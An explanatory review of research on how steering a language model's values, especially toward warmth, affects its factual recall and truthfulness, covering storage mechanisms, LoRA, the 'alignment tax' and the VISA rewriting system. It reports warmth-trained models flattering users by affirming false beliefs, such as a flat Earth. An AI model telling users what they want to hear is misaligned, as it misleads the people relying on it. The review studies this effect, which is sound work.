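# The trade-off between value alignment and factual knowledge in language models

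## Background: how facts and values are stored, changed and measured in a language model

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, and most of the facts in its answers come from the text its developers trained it on. Developers also shape its value orientation, which is its consistent tendency to favour certain values in its answers, such as warmth, security or tradition. The trade-off between value alignment and factual knowledge is a side effect of this shaping. After its values change, a model may recall fewer facts or make more false claims.

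*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives an example in which a user says they feel down, asks whether the Earth is flat, and adds that they think it is. The original model answers that the Earth is a sphere. A version that the researchers had trained to use a warmer tone offers sympathy and then says, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" The training examples were ordinary chatbot replies that GPT-4o had rewritten under instructions to keep their factual content unchanged.

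A model that gets the shape of the Earth wrong after training on a few thousand friendly replies has probably not lost the fact, but a test scores its answer the same as one from a model that never learned it. Researchers explain lower factual accuracy under value steering (any deliberate change of a model's value orientation) in four ways: facts and values compete for the same parameters, some values bring factual errors with them, any narrow fine-tuning damages recall, or the facts remain stored but go unused. Choosing among these explanations requires some understanding of what a stored fact is and what each kind of steering changes.

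### How a model stores and recalls a fact

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model common in this research, has about eight billion. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm runs the model over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). To continue "Beats Music is owned by" correctly, the model has to produce the owner's name, so some trace of the fact ends up in the weights. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, cites an estimate that a fully trained model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, or roughly two gigabytes for eight billion parameters.

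Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the state of token *i* after layer ℓ as

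$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where *x* is a long list of numbers (a vector), *a* is what attention adds and *m* is what the feed-forward network adds. The state is a running total. The feed-forward term has its own formula:

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F\,\sigma\big(W_I(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) offered an influential reading of this second formula, in which the matrix $W_I$ holds "keys" that each respond to some pattern in the text. The strength of each response, after the function σ, determines how much of a matching entry in $W_F$ goes into the output. Researchers usually call a key together with its matching entry a neuron. Attention accounts for only about a third of a typical transformer's parameters, so the feed-forward layers have a lot of room for such memories.

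Geva and colleagues then traced how a fact gets from there to the answer. For "Beats Music is owned by", the early feed-forward layers add many associations with the company, relevant or not, to the state at the last token of its name. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the state for "Joe Montana" came to favour words such as "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the end of the prompt. In the upper layers, attention heads, the parallel units inside each attention part, use the relation to extract the matching item, "Apple". As evidence, the researchers blocked information from the subject's tokens from reaching the end of the prompt in the middle and upper layers, and the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. They studied only questions that the model already got right, so their account describes successful recall and explains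 less about how recall fails.

Later work complicates this picture. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some attention heads draw mostly on the subject, some mostly on the relation and some on both, and that their contributions add up to the answer. Heads that draw on the subject also extract attributes irrelevant to the question. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that a subject has to pass through before the model can give the right answer. Across 2,000 facts per model, the sets averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, and for four in five facts a second, deeper set of layers also worked. They call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading". If the model also uses the second set of layers in normal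 operation, damage to a few layers need not erase a fact. However, Hochman and colleagues found these second sets by intervening on the model, and do not know whether it uses them without intervention.

Retrieval can also go wrong without any change to the weights. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and recorded its internal state at the end of the question. They compared this with the state for China and isolated a part of the difference that identified the country, excluding the part that encoded a continent. Reversing the isolated part midway through the computation changed both the answer and the continent information that formed in later layers. In a related test with two countries in one prompt, Llama showed no such sustained effect, so the mechanism may vary between model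 families.

Language models represent far more features than they have neurons, a phenomenon called superposition. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates recall with an idealised feed-forward layer that combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into one feature and then retrieves "plays basketball". In a real model, however, each such feature is a pattern across many neurons, and a neuron that helps recall one fact usually contributes to much else.

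### Values, and what each way of changing them alters

No comparable step-by-step account exists for values, and researchers infer them from models' answers. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 survey-style queries to each of 106 models. They treat the values in the answers as depending jointly on the weights, the prompt and any reasoning the model writes out before it answers. On this view, a model's value orientation is stored partly in the weights, alongside facts, and comes partly from the context.

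Zhang and colleagues, like many others in the field, use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite, so pushing a person or a model toward security would tend to push them away from stimulation. Warmth, the trait in the flat-Earth example, is not one of the ten, and neither is safety or helpfulness. A result about one of these traits or values may not apply to the others.

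The simplest way to steer a model is with a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the user's message. It changes only the context, so deleting it restores the original behaviour. In activation steering, the operator adds a chosen vector to the running total at one or more layers during generation. The vector might be a direction that separates cautious from reckless answers. Neither method changes the weights, so neither can erase a fact stored in them, even if the model's answers change.

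Training changes the weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. The warmth study used 3,667 of them, from 1,617 conversations. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

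Much of the research uses a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes an original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices whose product acts as a correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank *r* sets how thin LoRA's two added matrices are, and α scales the correction they make to *W*. Ibrahim and colleagues used a rank of 8 and an α of 16 for their four open models. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. Because *W* never changes, removing the correction restores the original model exactly. When LoRA training "erases" a fact, the model fails to produce it only while the correction is added to the original weights.

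How far a value moves depends on both the method and the value. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, a prompt shifted the value of power by 0.165 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while SFT shifted it by 0.835. The gap was much smaller for benevolence, which shifted by 0.600 with a prompt and 0.763 with SFT. A comparison of prompting with training may therefore compare a small change in values with a large one, and if prompting loses fewer facts, that could simply be because it changes the values less.

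### Four losses that look alike

When a steered model gets a fact wrong, at least four different things may have happened.

The first is erasure, where the weights no longer hold the fact in a form that any question could bring out. Most people picture this when they hear that a model has forgotten something. It is the hardest loss to prove, because a model that fails every question tried might still answer one worded differently.

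In a retrieval failure, a fact is stored in the model's weights but the model does not recall it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such failures from missing facts, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, the model sees the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, then either completes the sentence or answers a question. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers are right on either task. It counts as known only if the model also passes four questions without the passage, two from subject to object and two in reverse. A model may correctly say where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that first played at that venue. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. The paper did not study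 value steering, but its figures provide a baseline because they show that models fail to recall many stored facts even without steering.

Suppression occurs when a model can retrieve a fact but gives an answer that omits or contradicts it. The best-known form is sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's stated belief even when the belief is false. Ibrahim and colleagues detect sycophancy by asking each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. Questions that the model gets wrong both times do not affect the comparison. If the model answers correctly only without the added belief, the fact was available to it. However, the user's remark may have disrupted retrieval itself, rather than causing the model to suppress a fact it had retrieved. Distinguishing between these two cases requires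 looking inside the model.

Rewriting loss occurs when a model adds or drops facts while rewriting a text to express a value. *VISA* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measures it with a second model, which checks whether the rewrite follows from the original, to detect invention, and whether the original follows from the rewrite, to detect omission. With a simple instruction, GPT-4o scored 0.82 for avoiding invention and 0.72 for avoiding omission. When told to reason first, it scored 0.59 and 0.77, so it invented more and omitted less. In one example, GPT-4o had to rewrite advice on prioritising tasks to reflect five of the Schwartz values. It added collective well-being and sustainable practices, and its overall consistency score fell to 0.03. Chen and colleagues chose this extreme case to show the advantage of their own method. Because the model is given the facts in the original text, a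 poor score is not evidence of what it would recall without that text.

### What the standard tests can detect

Studies of the trade-off rely mostly on a handful of public benchmarks, none of which was designed for this purpose.

| Benchmark | Task | Losses it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions with short, checkable answers | Erasure and retrieval failure, without separating them |
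| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a popular misconception | Erasure, retrieval failure or suppression, without separating them |
| MedQA | Questions from medical examinations | Erasure and retrieval failure, mixed with errors of reasoning |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Mainly erasure, because the right answer is there to recognise |
| MASK | Statements under pressure, compared with the model's answers to neutral questions | Suppression |

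None of the five benchmarks detects rewriting loss, which requires comparing two texts. How a study uses a benchmark matters as much as which one it chooses. TriviaQA detects suppression when the researcher adds a false belief to each question. MASK loses its special strength when a study takes only its questions. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues used its 125 disinformation prompts to test whether models promote conspiracy theories, and counted a refusal as correct. They also turned MedQA's exam cases into questions about a brother or a daughter, and collected free-text answers.

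MMLU scores need particular caution because many papers cite a steady score as evidence that steering did no harm. Calderon and colleagues found that models do worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they have to produce the answer, but not when they only have to pick it from a list. Retrieval can therefore fail without lowering a multiple-choice score. The warmth study fits this pattern, since four of its five models kept roughly their original MMLU scores while free-text errors rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The exception was Llama-8b, the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A steady score on a broad multiple-choice test is evidence that the model's knowledge was not erased wholesale, but it is weak evidence about anything else.

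### Lower recall is not the same as more hallucination

Factual recall means answering a question correctly from what the model learned in training, with no documents supplied. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. Models sometimes decline to answer, so a fall in one does not necessarily mean a rise in the other, although people often assume it does.

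Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and declines 5. After being steered toward caution, it gets 74 right and 12 wrong, and declines 14. Its accuracy over all questions drops from 80% to 74%. But it attempted 95 questions before and 86 after, so the share of its attempts that were wrong also falls, from 15/95 (15.8%) to 12/86 (14.0%). The change hurts users who rely on the model for answers, but slightly helps those who mainly worry about being misled. These totals don't show whether the model lost any facts, because it may be declining questions it could still answer.

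A paper's scoring rules partly determine which of these figures it reports. Ibrahim and colleagues leave refusals out of their error rates, except on the disinformation prompts. Calderon and colleagues divide the number of correct answers by the total number of correct and incorrect answers, which also leaves out questions the model did not attempt. The cautious model above would count as an improvement under either rule, but as a loss under plain accuracy.

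Warmth produces another pattern, in which a false answer replaces a correct one. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a short summary of the *Nature* paper, gives the example of a question about whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warmer one might reply that coughing "can sometimes provide relief". Recall then falls and hallucination rises, and the change is visible under any scoring rule.

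### The term "alignment tax"

The loss of other abilities that comes with training a model toward human preferences or values is usually called the alignment tax. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to measure it in language models. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" and began with only a prompt, about 4,600 words of invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. They tested it on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models typically got worse at language and coding tasks, "presumably because they are confused by it", while the large ones did about as well with the prompt as without.

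Three months later, in March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of training. The paper, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used RLHF and reported "minimal performance regressions on public NLP datasets" (standard language-processing tests), while truthfulness improved. From the start, then, the alignment tax meant a loss of general ability, and a model could lose a little of that ability while making fewer false statements.

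The phrase has since taken on two meanings. Chen and Shen (2026), in *VALUE ALIGNMENT TAX*, use "value alignment tax" for shifts among values. They have models rate actions in everyday scenarios before and after steering toward or away from one Schwartz value, then measure how closely the resulting shifts in all ten values move together. The calculation doesn't involve facts, so a model could score high on this tax without forgetting anything. Chen, Ji and colleagues, in the VISA paper of the same year, use the same term for interference between a model's knowledge and its values. This includes the loss of facts under value steering and value drift, an unintended change in values when a model trains on facts.

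## The view that facts and values compete for the same parameters

A model's weights encode both facts and values, and fine-tuning adjusts many of those weights at once. Fine-tuning a model to be more cautious or more traditional might therefore disturb facts that depend on the same weights. Chen and colleagues state this view most strongly in the VISA paper, where they claim that learning facts shifts a model's values, that enforcing values makes it lose facts, and that both effects stem from the "entanglement of knowledge and values within a single set of model parameters".

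Each claim needs its own evidence. For instance, a model's values could change during training on mathematics simply because the model copies the tone of the examples.

### From learning facts to shifting values

Chen and colleagues offer the most evidence for value drift. They fine-tuned three base models of different sizes on mathematics problems, medical reasoning and legal contracts, all of which look neutral. They measured values with 60 questions on four scales: traditional versus secular-rational, survival versus self-expression, collectivist versus individualist, and traditional versus progressive gender roles. These scales come from cross-cultural survey research and differ from the ten Schwartz values that the rest of the paper uses. Each model answered each question 20 times. GPT-4o compared every answer with a fixed reference answer and picked the one that was, for example, more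 secular-rational. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o picked the model's answer.

Chen and colleagues report that the models' values shifted "sharply", but they show the shifts on a chart without giving numbers. They do give numbers for a later experiment in which they fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on the MATH-500 problem set. Value drift, where 0 means no change, was 0.1191 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.0769 in the 8-billion-parameter model. They do not say whether these figures are average changes in win rate. If they are, the smaller model's values moved by about 12 percentage points, a noticeable shift after training on a few hundred maths problems.

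The smaller model also learned less, with its accuracy on the mathematics part of MMLU rising by 1.6 points, compared with 5.5 for the larger one. So drift was not simply proportional to learning. Competition for parameters could still explain the pattern, since a small model has fewer parameters in which to keep facts and values separate, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Chen and colleagues also say that the models drift by absorbing "latent biases" from the training data. This mechanism differs from competition because a model with unlimited capacity would absorb those biases too. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence of this absorption in *Value Drifts*. They trained the same three-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on two popular instruction datasets and tracked its stance on immigration. WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised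 the average probability of a neutral stance by 0.38, and neutrality was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support for immigration by 0.15. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to stay neutral on such questions. The model's values moved toward those in the data, which interference between weights would not by itself cause.

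Other evidence is closer to the competition view. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned four models on mathematics or programming and measured 15 traits, including truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal of harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points. The researchers suggest that early updates interfere broadly with parameters that the traits share with the new task. As evidence, they report that changes in the models' internal representations of several traits tracked changes in their behaviour, with correlations as high as 0.95.

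However, 28 of the 60 average scores rose and 30 fell, and beneficial changes were about as common as harmful ones. If facts and values competed for the same parameters, we would expect mostly losses. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with rewards for answers that a program can check, moved the scores by only 1.53 points. The models had one set of parameters under both methods, so sharing alone cannot explain the threefold difference in how far the scores moved. The way training changes those parameters must also matter.

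### From enforcing values to losing facts

The reverse effect, which Chen and colleagues call knowledge forgetting, is the one that would explain lower factual recall after value steering, but their evidence for it is thin. They write that enforcing a value orientation, for example by prompting, "often causes the model to lose or betray factual knowledge", but they do not report an experiment that asks a model factual questions before and after steering. Their closest evidence comes from rewriting tasks, where the input already contains the facts.

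Prompting is also an awkward example for their explanation because it doesn't change the weights. A prompt might still disrupt retrieval by changing the model's internal activity, but "forgetting" would be the wrong word for that.

Bhatia and colleagues' models shifted greatly in stance but did no worse on the general benchmarks MMLU, HellaSwag, GPQA and PIQA. A model's values can evidently change a lot without a broad loss of knowledge. However, all four benchmarks are multiple-choice, which makes them weaker evidence about recall. The training also taught base models to follow instructions, which may have raised scores enough to hide a small loss of knowledge.

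Sharing parameters between a caring style and factual ability may even help. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) compares ways of selecting fine-tuning examples so that they disturb other behaviour as little as possible. Medical training improved MedQA results but lowered TruthfulQA scores under every standard selection method. Training on emotional-support conversations, however, improved scores on both MMLU and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The paper explains the gains by saying that emotional support draws on the same world knowledge and social reasoning as those tests.

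### What a small update does to stored facts

A short calculation shows when sharing produces a loss and when it produces a gain. Let θ stand for all the model's weights and let $L_F(\theta)$ be its factual loss, a number that is low when the model gives high probability to correct answers. Value training changes the weights by a small amount Δ. The factual loss then changes by approximately

$$L_F(\theta+\Delta)-L_F(\theta)\;\approx\; g^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta$$

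The gradient *g* lists how steeply the factual loss rises as each weight increases. The matrix *H* holds the curvature, or how quickly those slopes change. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) uses this expansion to describe forgetting in models that learn one task after another.

The dot product $g^{\top}\Delta$ is negative when value training happens to push the weights in a direction that also lowers factual loss, and the model then gets better at facts. This may have happened with the emotional-support conversations. When the dot product is positive, the two goals conflict. Some training methods remove the conflicting part of each update. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) does this for safety and reasoning, although losses from curvature remain.

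Facts and values begin to compete when the weights are near an optimum for facts. The factual loss is at a local minimum there, so its slope is zero and only the curvature term remains. Curvature at a minimum is never negative, so any small step either leaves the factual loss unchanged or raises it. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) derives its measure of forgetting from this curvature term, assuming that the model has finished learning its earlier task.

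Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and a factual loss of

$$L_F=\frac{4a^2+b^2}{2}$$

The optimum is at *a* = *b* = 0. If value training moves *a* by 0.3, the factual loss rises by 4 × 0.09 / 2 = 0.18. If it moves *b* by 0.3 instead, the loss rises by 0.09 / 2 = 0.045. The step along *a* raises the loss four times as much because the curvature in that direction is four times as high.

Now suppose the model expresses the new value well enough once *a* + *b* reaches 0.3. Moving only *b* damages factual knowledge much less than moving only *a*. Moving both does even less damage if *a* = 0.06 and *b* = 0.24. The damage is then 0.036, a fifth of what moving only *a* would cause. So even though both weights affect both the value and the facts, the damage depends on how the change is divided between them. If a third weight affected the value but not the facts, moving it instead would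 cause no factual damage.

Language models probably do not sit at such an optimum for factual questions. Pretraining minimises error over all kinds of text, and answers to questions are a small part of that text. Calderon and colleagues also found that strong models fail to recall a quarter or more of the facts they encode unless they reason first, which suggests room for improvement. The gradient term probably still matters in practice, so value training could help recall as well as harm it.

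The number of weights raises a further difficulty. Add 9,998 weights to the example, none of which affects the facts, and take a step of length 0.3 in a random direction. The average loss is the squared step times the total curvature, divided by twice the number of weights:

$$\frac{0.3^2\times(4+1)}{2\times 10{,}000}=0.0000225$$

With only the two original weights, it would be 0.1125. In a model with billions of weights, an update unrelated to facts should hardly affect them.

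Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove a general version of this result for alignment skills such as refusing harmful requests. They argue that harmless fine-tuning still damages these skills because training follows a curved path. An update may start at right angles to the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the new task's loss can bend its path toward them. Under their assumptions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

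Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets. After full fine-tuning, a score for the overlap between the update and the safety-sensitive directions separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones. It did not do so after LoRA training, which matters because many studies of value steering use LoRA. Springer and colleagues name factual correctness as another skill the theory should apply to, but they measured only how harmful the models' answers were. Facts may behave differently, because there are a great many of them and they need not depend on one small set of sensitive directions.

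The formula also contains nothing specific to values. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) points out that the loss on old material depends on how far and in what direction the weights moved, regardless of the procedure that moved them. Training on benevolence and training on French cooking would do equal damage if they changed the weights in the same way. Value training would pose a special threat to facts only if its updates tended to move the weights in directions to which factual recall is sensitive.

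### Superposition as a reason for overlap

Superposition is one reason facts and values might compete for the same parameters. A feature is anything a model represents internally, such as "this is a city" or "the user is sad", and each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity. A layer with 4,096 neurons can have only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents more features than that, some of their directions have to overlap slightly.

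*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect by training small networks to compress a set of features and then reconstruct them. When features were often active together, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important of five features and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a fully active feature also produces a reading of cos 72° = 0.31 for each neighbour, and of −0.81 for the two corners farther away. The network can filter out much of this noise with a nonlinear step at the output, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the filter also shrinks the genuine readings. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), an earlier review, explains that the arrangement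 can still be useful because most concepts are absent from most texts, which makes interference rare.

Overlap of this kind carries over to training. Suppose value training changes a weight matrix so that a value feature with direction *u* produces an additional output *w*. The simplest such change is $\Delta W = w\,u^{\top}$. The layer's response to a factual feature with direction *v* then changes by

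$$\Delta W\,v = w\,(u^{\top}v)$$

A change meant for the value feature also changes the factual feature by 31% as much if *u* and *v* are neighbours in the pentagon, and not at all if they are at right angles.

This condition concerns feature directions, so two features can share neurons without meeting it. For example, two neurons can represent two features, one with direction (0.71, 0.71) and the other with (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron responds to both features, but the dot product of the directions is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so changing one feature does not affect the other. For this reason, the superposition survey uses a definition based on feature directions. Finding the same neurons active for facts and values therefore does not establish interference.

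In a large model with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1.6%, far below the pentagon's 31%. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of overlap in its theory of the conflict between safety and capabilities. Incidental overlap exists only because the model has to pack many features into limited space, and it shrinks as models get wider unless the number of capabilities grows just as fast. Intrinsic overlap comes from the tasks themselves and remains in wider models. For example, persuading someone and manipulating them both require a model of what the person believes.

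Young's distinction is also useful for facts. The capital of Kenya has no obvious connection with benevolence, so any overlap between them is probably incidental and should matter less in larger models. A question about a medicine's safety may be more closely connected with the value of security. The larger Qwen3 model showed less value drift, which fits the idea of incidental overlap, but Young proposes a much stricter test that measures each task's loss across a family of model sizes.

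The theory also shows that a model need not lose any facts when the directions for a value and a capability partly overlap. If the two directions are 60 degrees apart, training can avoid the capability's direction and still achieve sin 60°, or 87%, of the largest possible gain in the value. Young's "tax rate" is the square of the overlap, so it discards the overlap's sign. The rate is high even when the directions point the same way and the two goals improve together. These results hold only for small changes, and they assume that each trait corresponds to a straight direction.

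*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) provides some experimental support for uneven overlap. It found that, for the same gain in safety, safety training reduced general ability far more when it updated certain attention heads than when it updated others.

### VISA's remedy

If facts and values conflict because they share one set of parameters, an obvious remedy is to use two sets. VISA leaves the model that supplies the facts untouched and gives the work of expressing values to smaller models around it:

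1. The base model answers the user's question. Its weights are frozen, so value training cannot damage its knowledge.
2. A value detector reads the question and answer and estimates a score from −1 to 1 for each of the ten Schwartz values. Chen and colleagues trained it to reproduce value scores that came from GPT-4o.
3. An instruction translator converts a request such as "make this response more conservation-oriented" into a change in those scores. The system adds this change to the original scores and cuts off anything beyond −1 or 1. If an answer scores 0.5 for security and the request calls for an increase of 1, the target is 1.
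4. A rewriter receives the question, the original answer and the target scores, and produces a new version of the answer.

The rewriter in the main experiment is Qwen3-4B. It first imitated example rewrites and then learned through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each answer it writes eight versions, and training makes those that earn more than the group's average more likely. The reward is

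$$R=(\cos(v_{\text{rewrite}},v_{\text{target}})+1)+C$$

The cosine measures how closely the rewrite's ten value scores match the target in direction. *C* is the paper's score for factual consistency with the original answer.

A rewrite with a cosine of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.5 gets a reward of 1.9 + 0.5 = 2.4. One with a cosine of 0.6 and a consistency of 0.9 gets 1.6 + 0.9 = 2.5, so the version that better preserves the facts gets a slightly higher reward. In a group of only these two, GRPO would subtract the average of 2.45 and divide by the standard deviation of 0.05, giving them scores of −1 and +1, so even a small difference in reward can strongly affect training.

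Chen and colleagues describe consistency as "a foundational constraint", but the formula lets the rewriter give up some consistency for a higher value score. If the value-heavy version raised its consistency from 0.5 to 0.65, it would score 2.55 and be chosen, even though it preserves much less of the original than the other version. The cosine also ignores strength, so a rewrite that expresses every target value at half the requested intensity still gets the maximum value score.

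The main results compare the trained rewriter with the model it was trained from and with larger commercial models that were only prompted. The complex prompt gave detailed rules for changing values and preserving facts.

| System | Factual consistency | Value cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.2340 | 0.6742 |
| Qwen3-4B as VISA's rewriter | 0.8732 | 0.7075 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple prompt | 0.8406 | 0.6935 |
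| Gemini-3-Pro, complex prompt | 0.4931 | 0.7591 |

Consistency improved greatly over the untrained model, while the value cosine rose only from 0.67 to 0.71. Of the prompted systems, GPT-4o-mini preserved facts best and came within about 0.03 of VISA. Gemini-3-Pro matched the target values best but preserved facts least well. Across all nine combinations of commercial model and prompt, a closer match to the values generally went with lower consistency. This is the clearest trade-off in the paper, and it arose without any change to the models' weights.

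VISA's lead over GPT-4o-mini is less secure than it appears in the table. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives the GRPO-trained Qwen3-4B a consistency of 0.7604, below GPT-4o-mini's 0.8406. The rewriter was also trained on much the same measures that Chen and colleagues then used to test it, while the commercial models were not. Human evaluators, a more independent check, preferred VISA's rewrites in 57.0% of 668 comparisons, but they were mainly asked to judge values and overall quality, so the result provides little evidence about facts.

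### Whether the remedy confirms the diagnosis

A rewritten answer can be consistent with the original and still be false. If the base model gives the wrong year for a battle, a perfectly consistent rewriter repeats the mistake, and one that corrects it loses points for consistency. If the base model gets 80 of 100 questions right, a rewriter that preserves every statement also gets 80 right. VISA can at best keep value steering from making the answers worse. Chen and colleagues did not test whether it does so on factual questions with known answers.

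A successful rewriter would also leave the cause of the original loss unresolved, because the design guards against every proposed cause at once. The base model is frozen, so it cannot forget anything, whether from competition with values or from narrow fine-tuning in general. The rewriter receives the facts in the text, so it does not need to retrieve them. The consistency reward discourages errors that a value might otherwise introduce. Isolating the effect of shared parameters would require giving the same value training to the base model and to a separate rewriter, then asking both systems the same factual questions. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with SFT, DPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO), but in each case the model rewrote a text that already contained the facts.

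That comparison is some evidence against a fixed conflict. On Llama-3.1-8B, SFT cut consistency from 0.4194 to 0.1757 and moved the rewrites slightly further from the target values, while GRPO raised consistency to 0.8195 and moved them closer. The rewriter is itself a language model, so the right training can improve both goals within a single set of parameters. Methods that change values inside the base model, by projecting gradients or editing neurons, are a harder test because the model still has to recall facts with the same weights.

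Chen and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to separating the effect of the data from that of the parameters. They used the rewriter to express different values in the mathematics training examples, searched for the best combination, and trained the base model on the result. Value drift fell by 35% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model (from 0.1191 to 0.0775) and by 43% in the 8-billion one (from 0.0769 to 0.0437). Mathematics scores stayed within half a point of those from ordinary fine-tuning. The search optimized directly for high mathematics scores and low drift, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other tests. Even so, the models learned about as much mathematics in the same shared weights with considerably less drift, which suggests that a good part of the original drift came from the values in the training examples.

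## The view that some values bring factual errors with them

If training examples that teach mathematics can also teach a model values, then examples that teach values may also teach it habits of accuracy or inaccuracy. On this view, a model becomes less accurate after value steering mainly because of the particular value it was steered toward, not because of competition for parameters. For example, steering toward warmth might cause errors while steering toward achievement causes none.

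The conflict could come from what a value means or from how people usually express it. If being supportive means never telling people they are wrong, no training data can make a model both fully supportive and fully accurate. If supportive people merely tend to avoid corrections, a model could learn to be both from examples of people who manage it.

Ibrahim and colleagues, whose warmth study is the main evidence for this view, trace the conflict to how people talk. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions. People who want to protect a relationship often soften hard truths, tell white lies or avoid being direct, so warm wording and avoidance of contradiction should often occur together in the text that models learn from. Ibrahim and colleagues predicted that training a model to use warmer wording would make it less accurate, especially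 when the right answer contradicts the user.

A small calculation shows how this could happen without the model losing any facts. Suppose half of all replies to mistaken people are warm and half are neutral, and that 50% of the warm replies let the mistake pass, compared with 10% of the neutral ones. A model that imitates this mixture lets a mistake pass with probability

$$P(\text{pass})=0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.1=0.30$$

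If fine-tuning makes 90% of the model's replies warm, and warm replies still let half of all mistakes pass, the probability that a mistake passes rises to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. This can happen even if none of the fine-tuning examples contains an error. But the result depends on warm replies staying as lenient as before, and fine-tuning on warm replies that correct people would make them less lenient.

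### Training and testing the warm models

The conversations came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by users. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled equally from refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and other requests, so that the models would not learn warmth in only one kind of task. GPT-4o then rewrote the 3,667 replies in the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with instructions to validate the user's feelings, say "we" and avoid making the replies much longer.

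The researchers checked the rewriting by comparing 50 of the new replies with the originals. If 2% of the replies had a flaw, a sample of that size would miss it more than a third of the time, so a few softened facts may have reached the training data.

They trained five models: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They trained the first four, which are open models, using LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16. For GPT-4o they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which adjusts all the weights. They measured warmth by using GPT-2, a small model, to estimate how much more likely a text was after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes. That amounts to a few hundred updates at most, so the training more plausibly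 drew on a link the models had already learned than taught them a new one.

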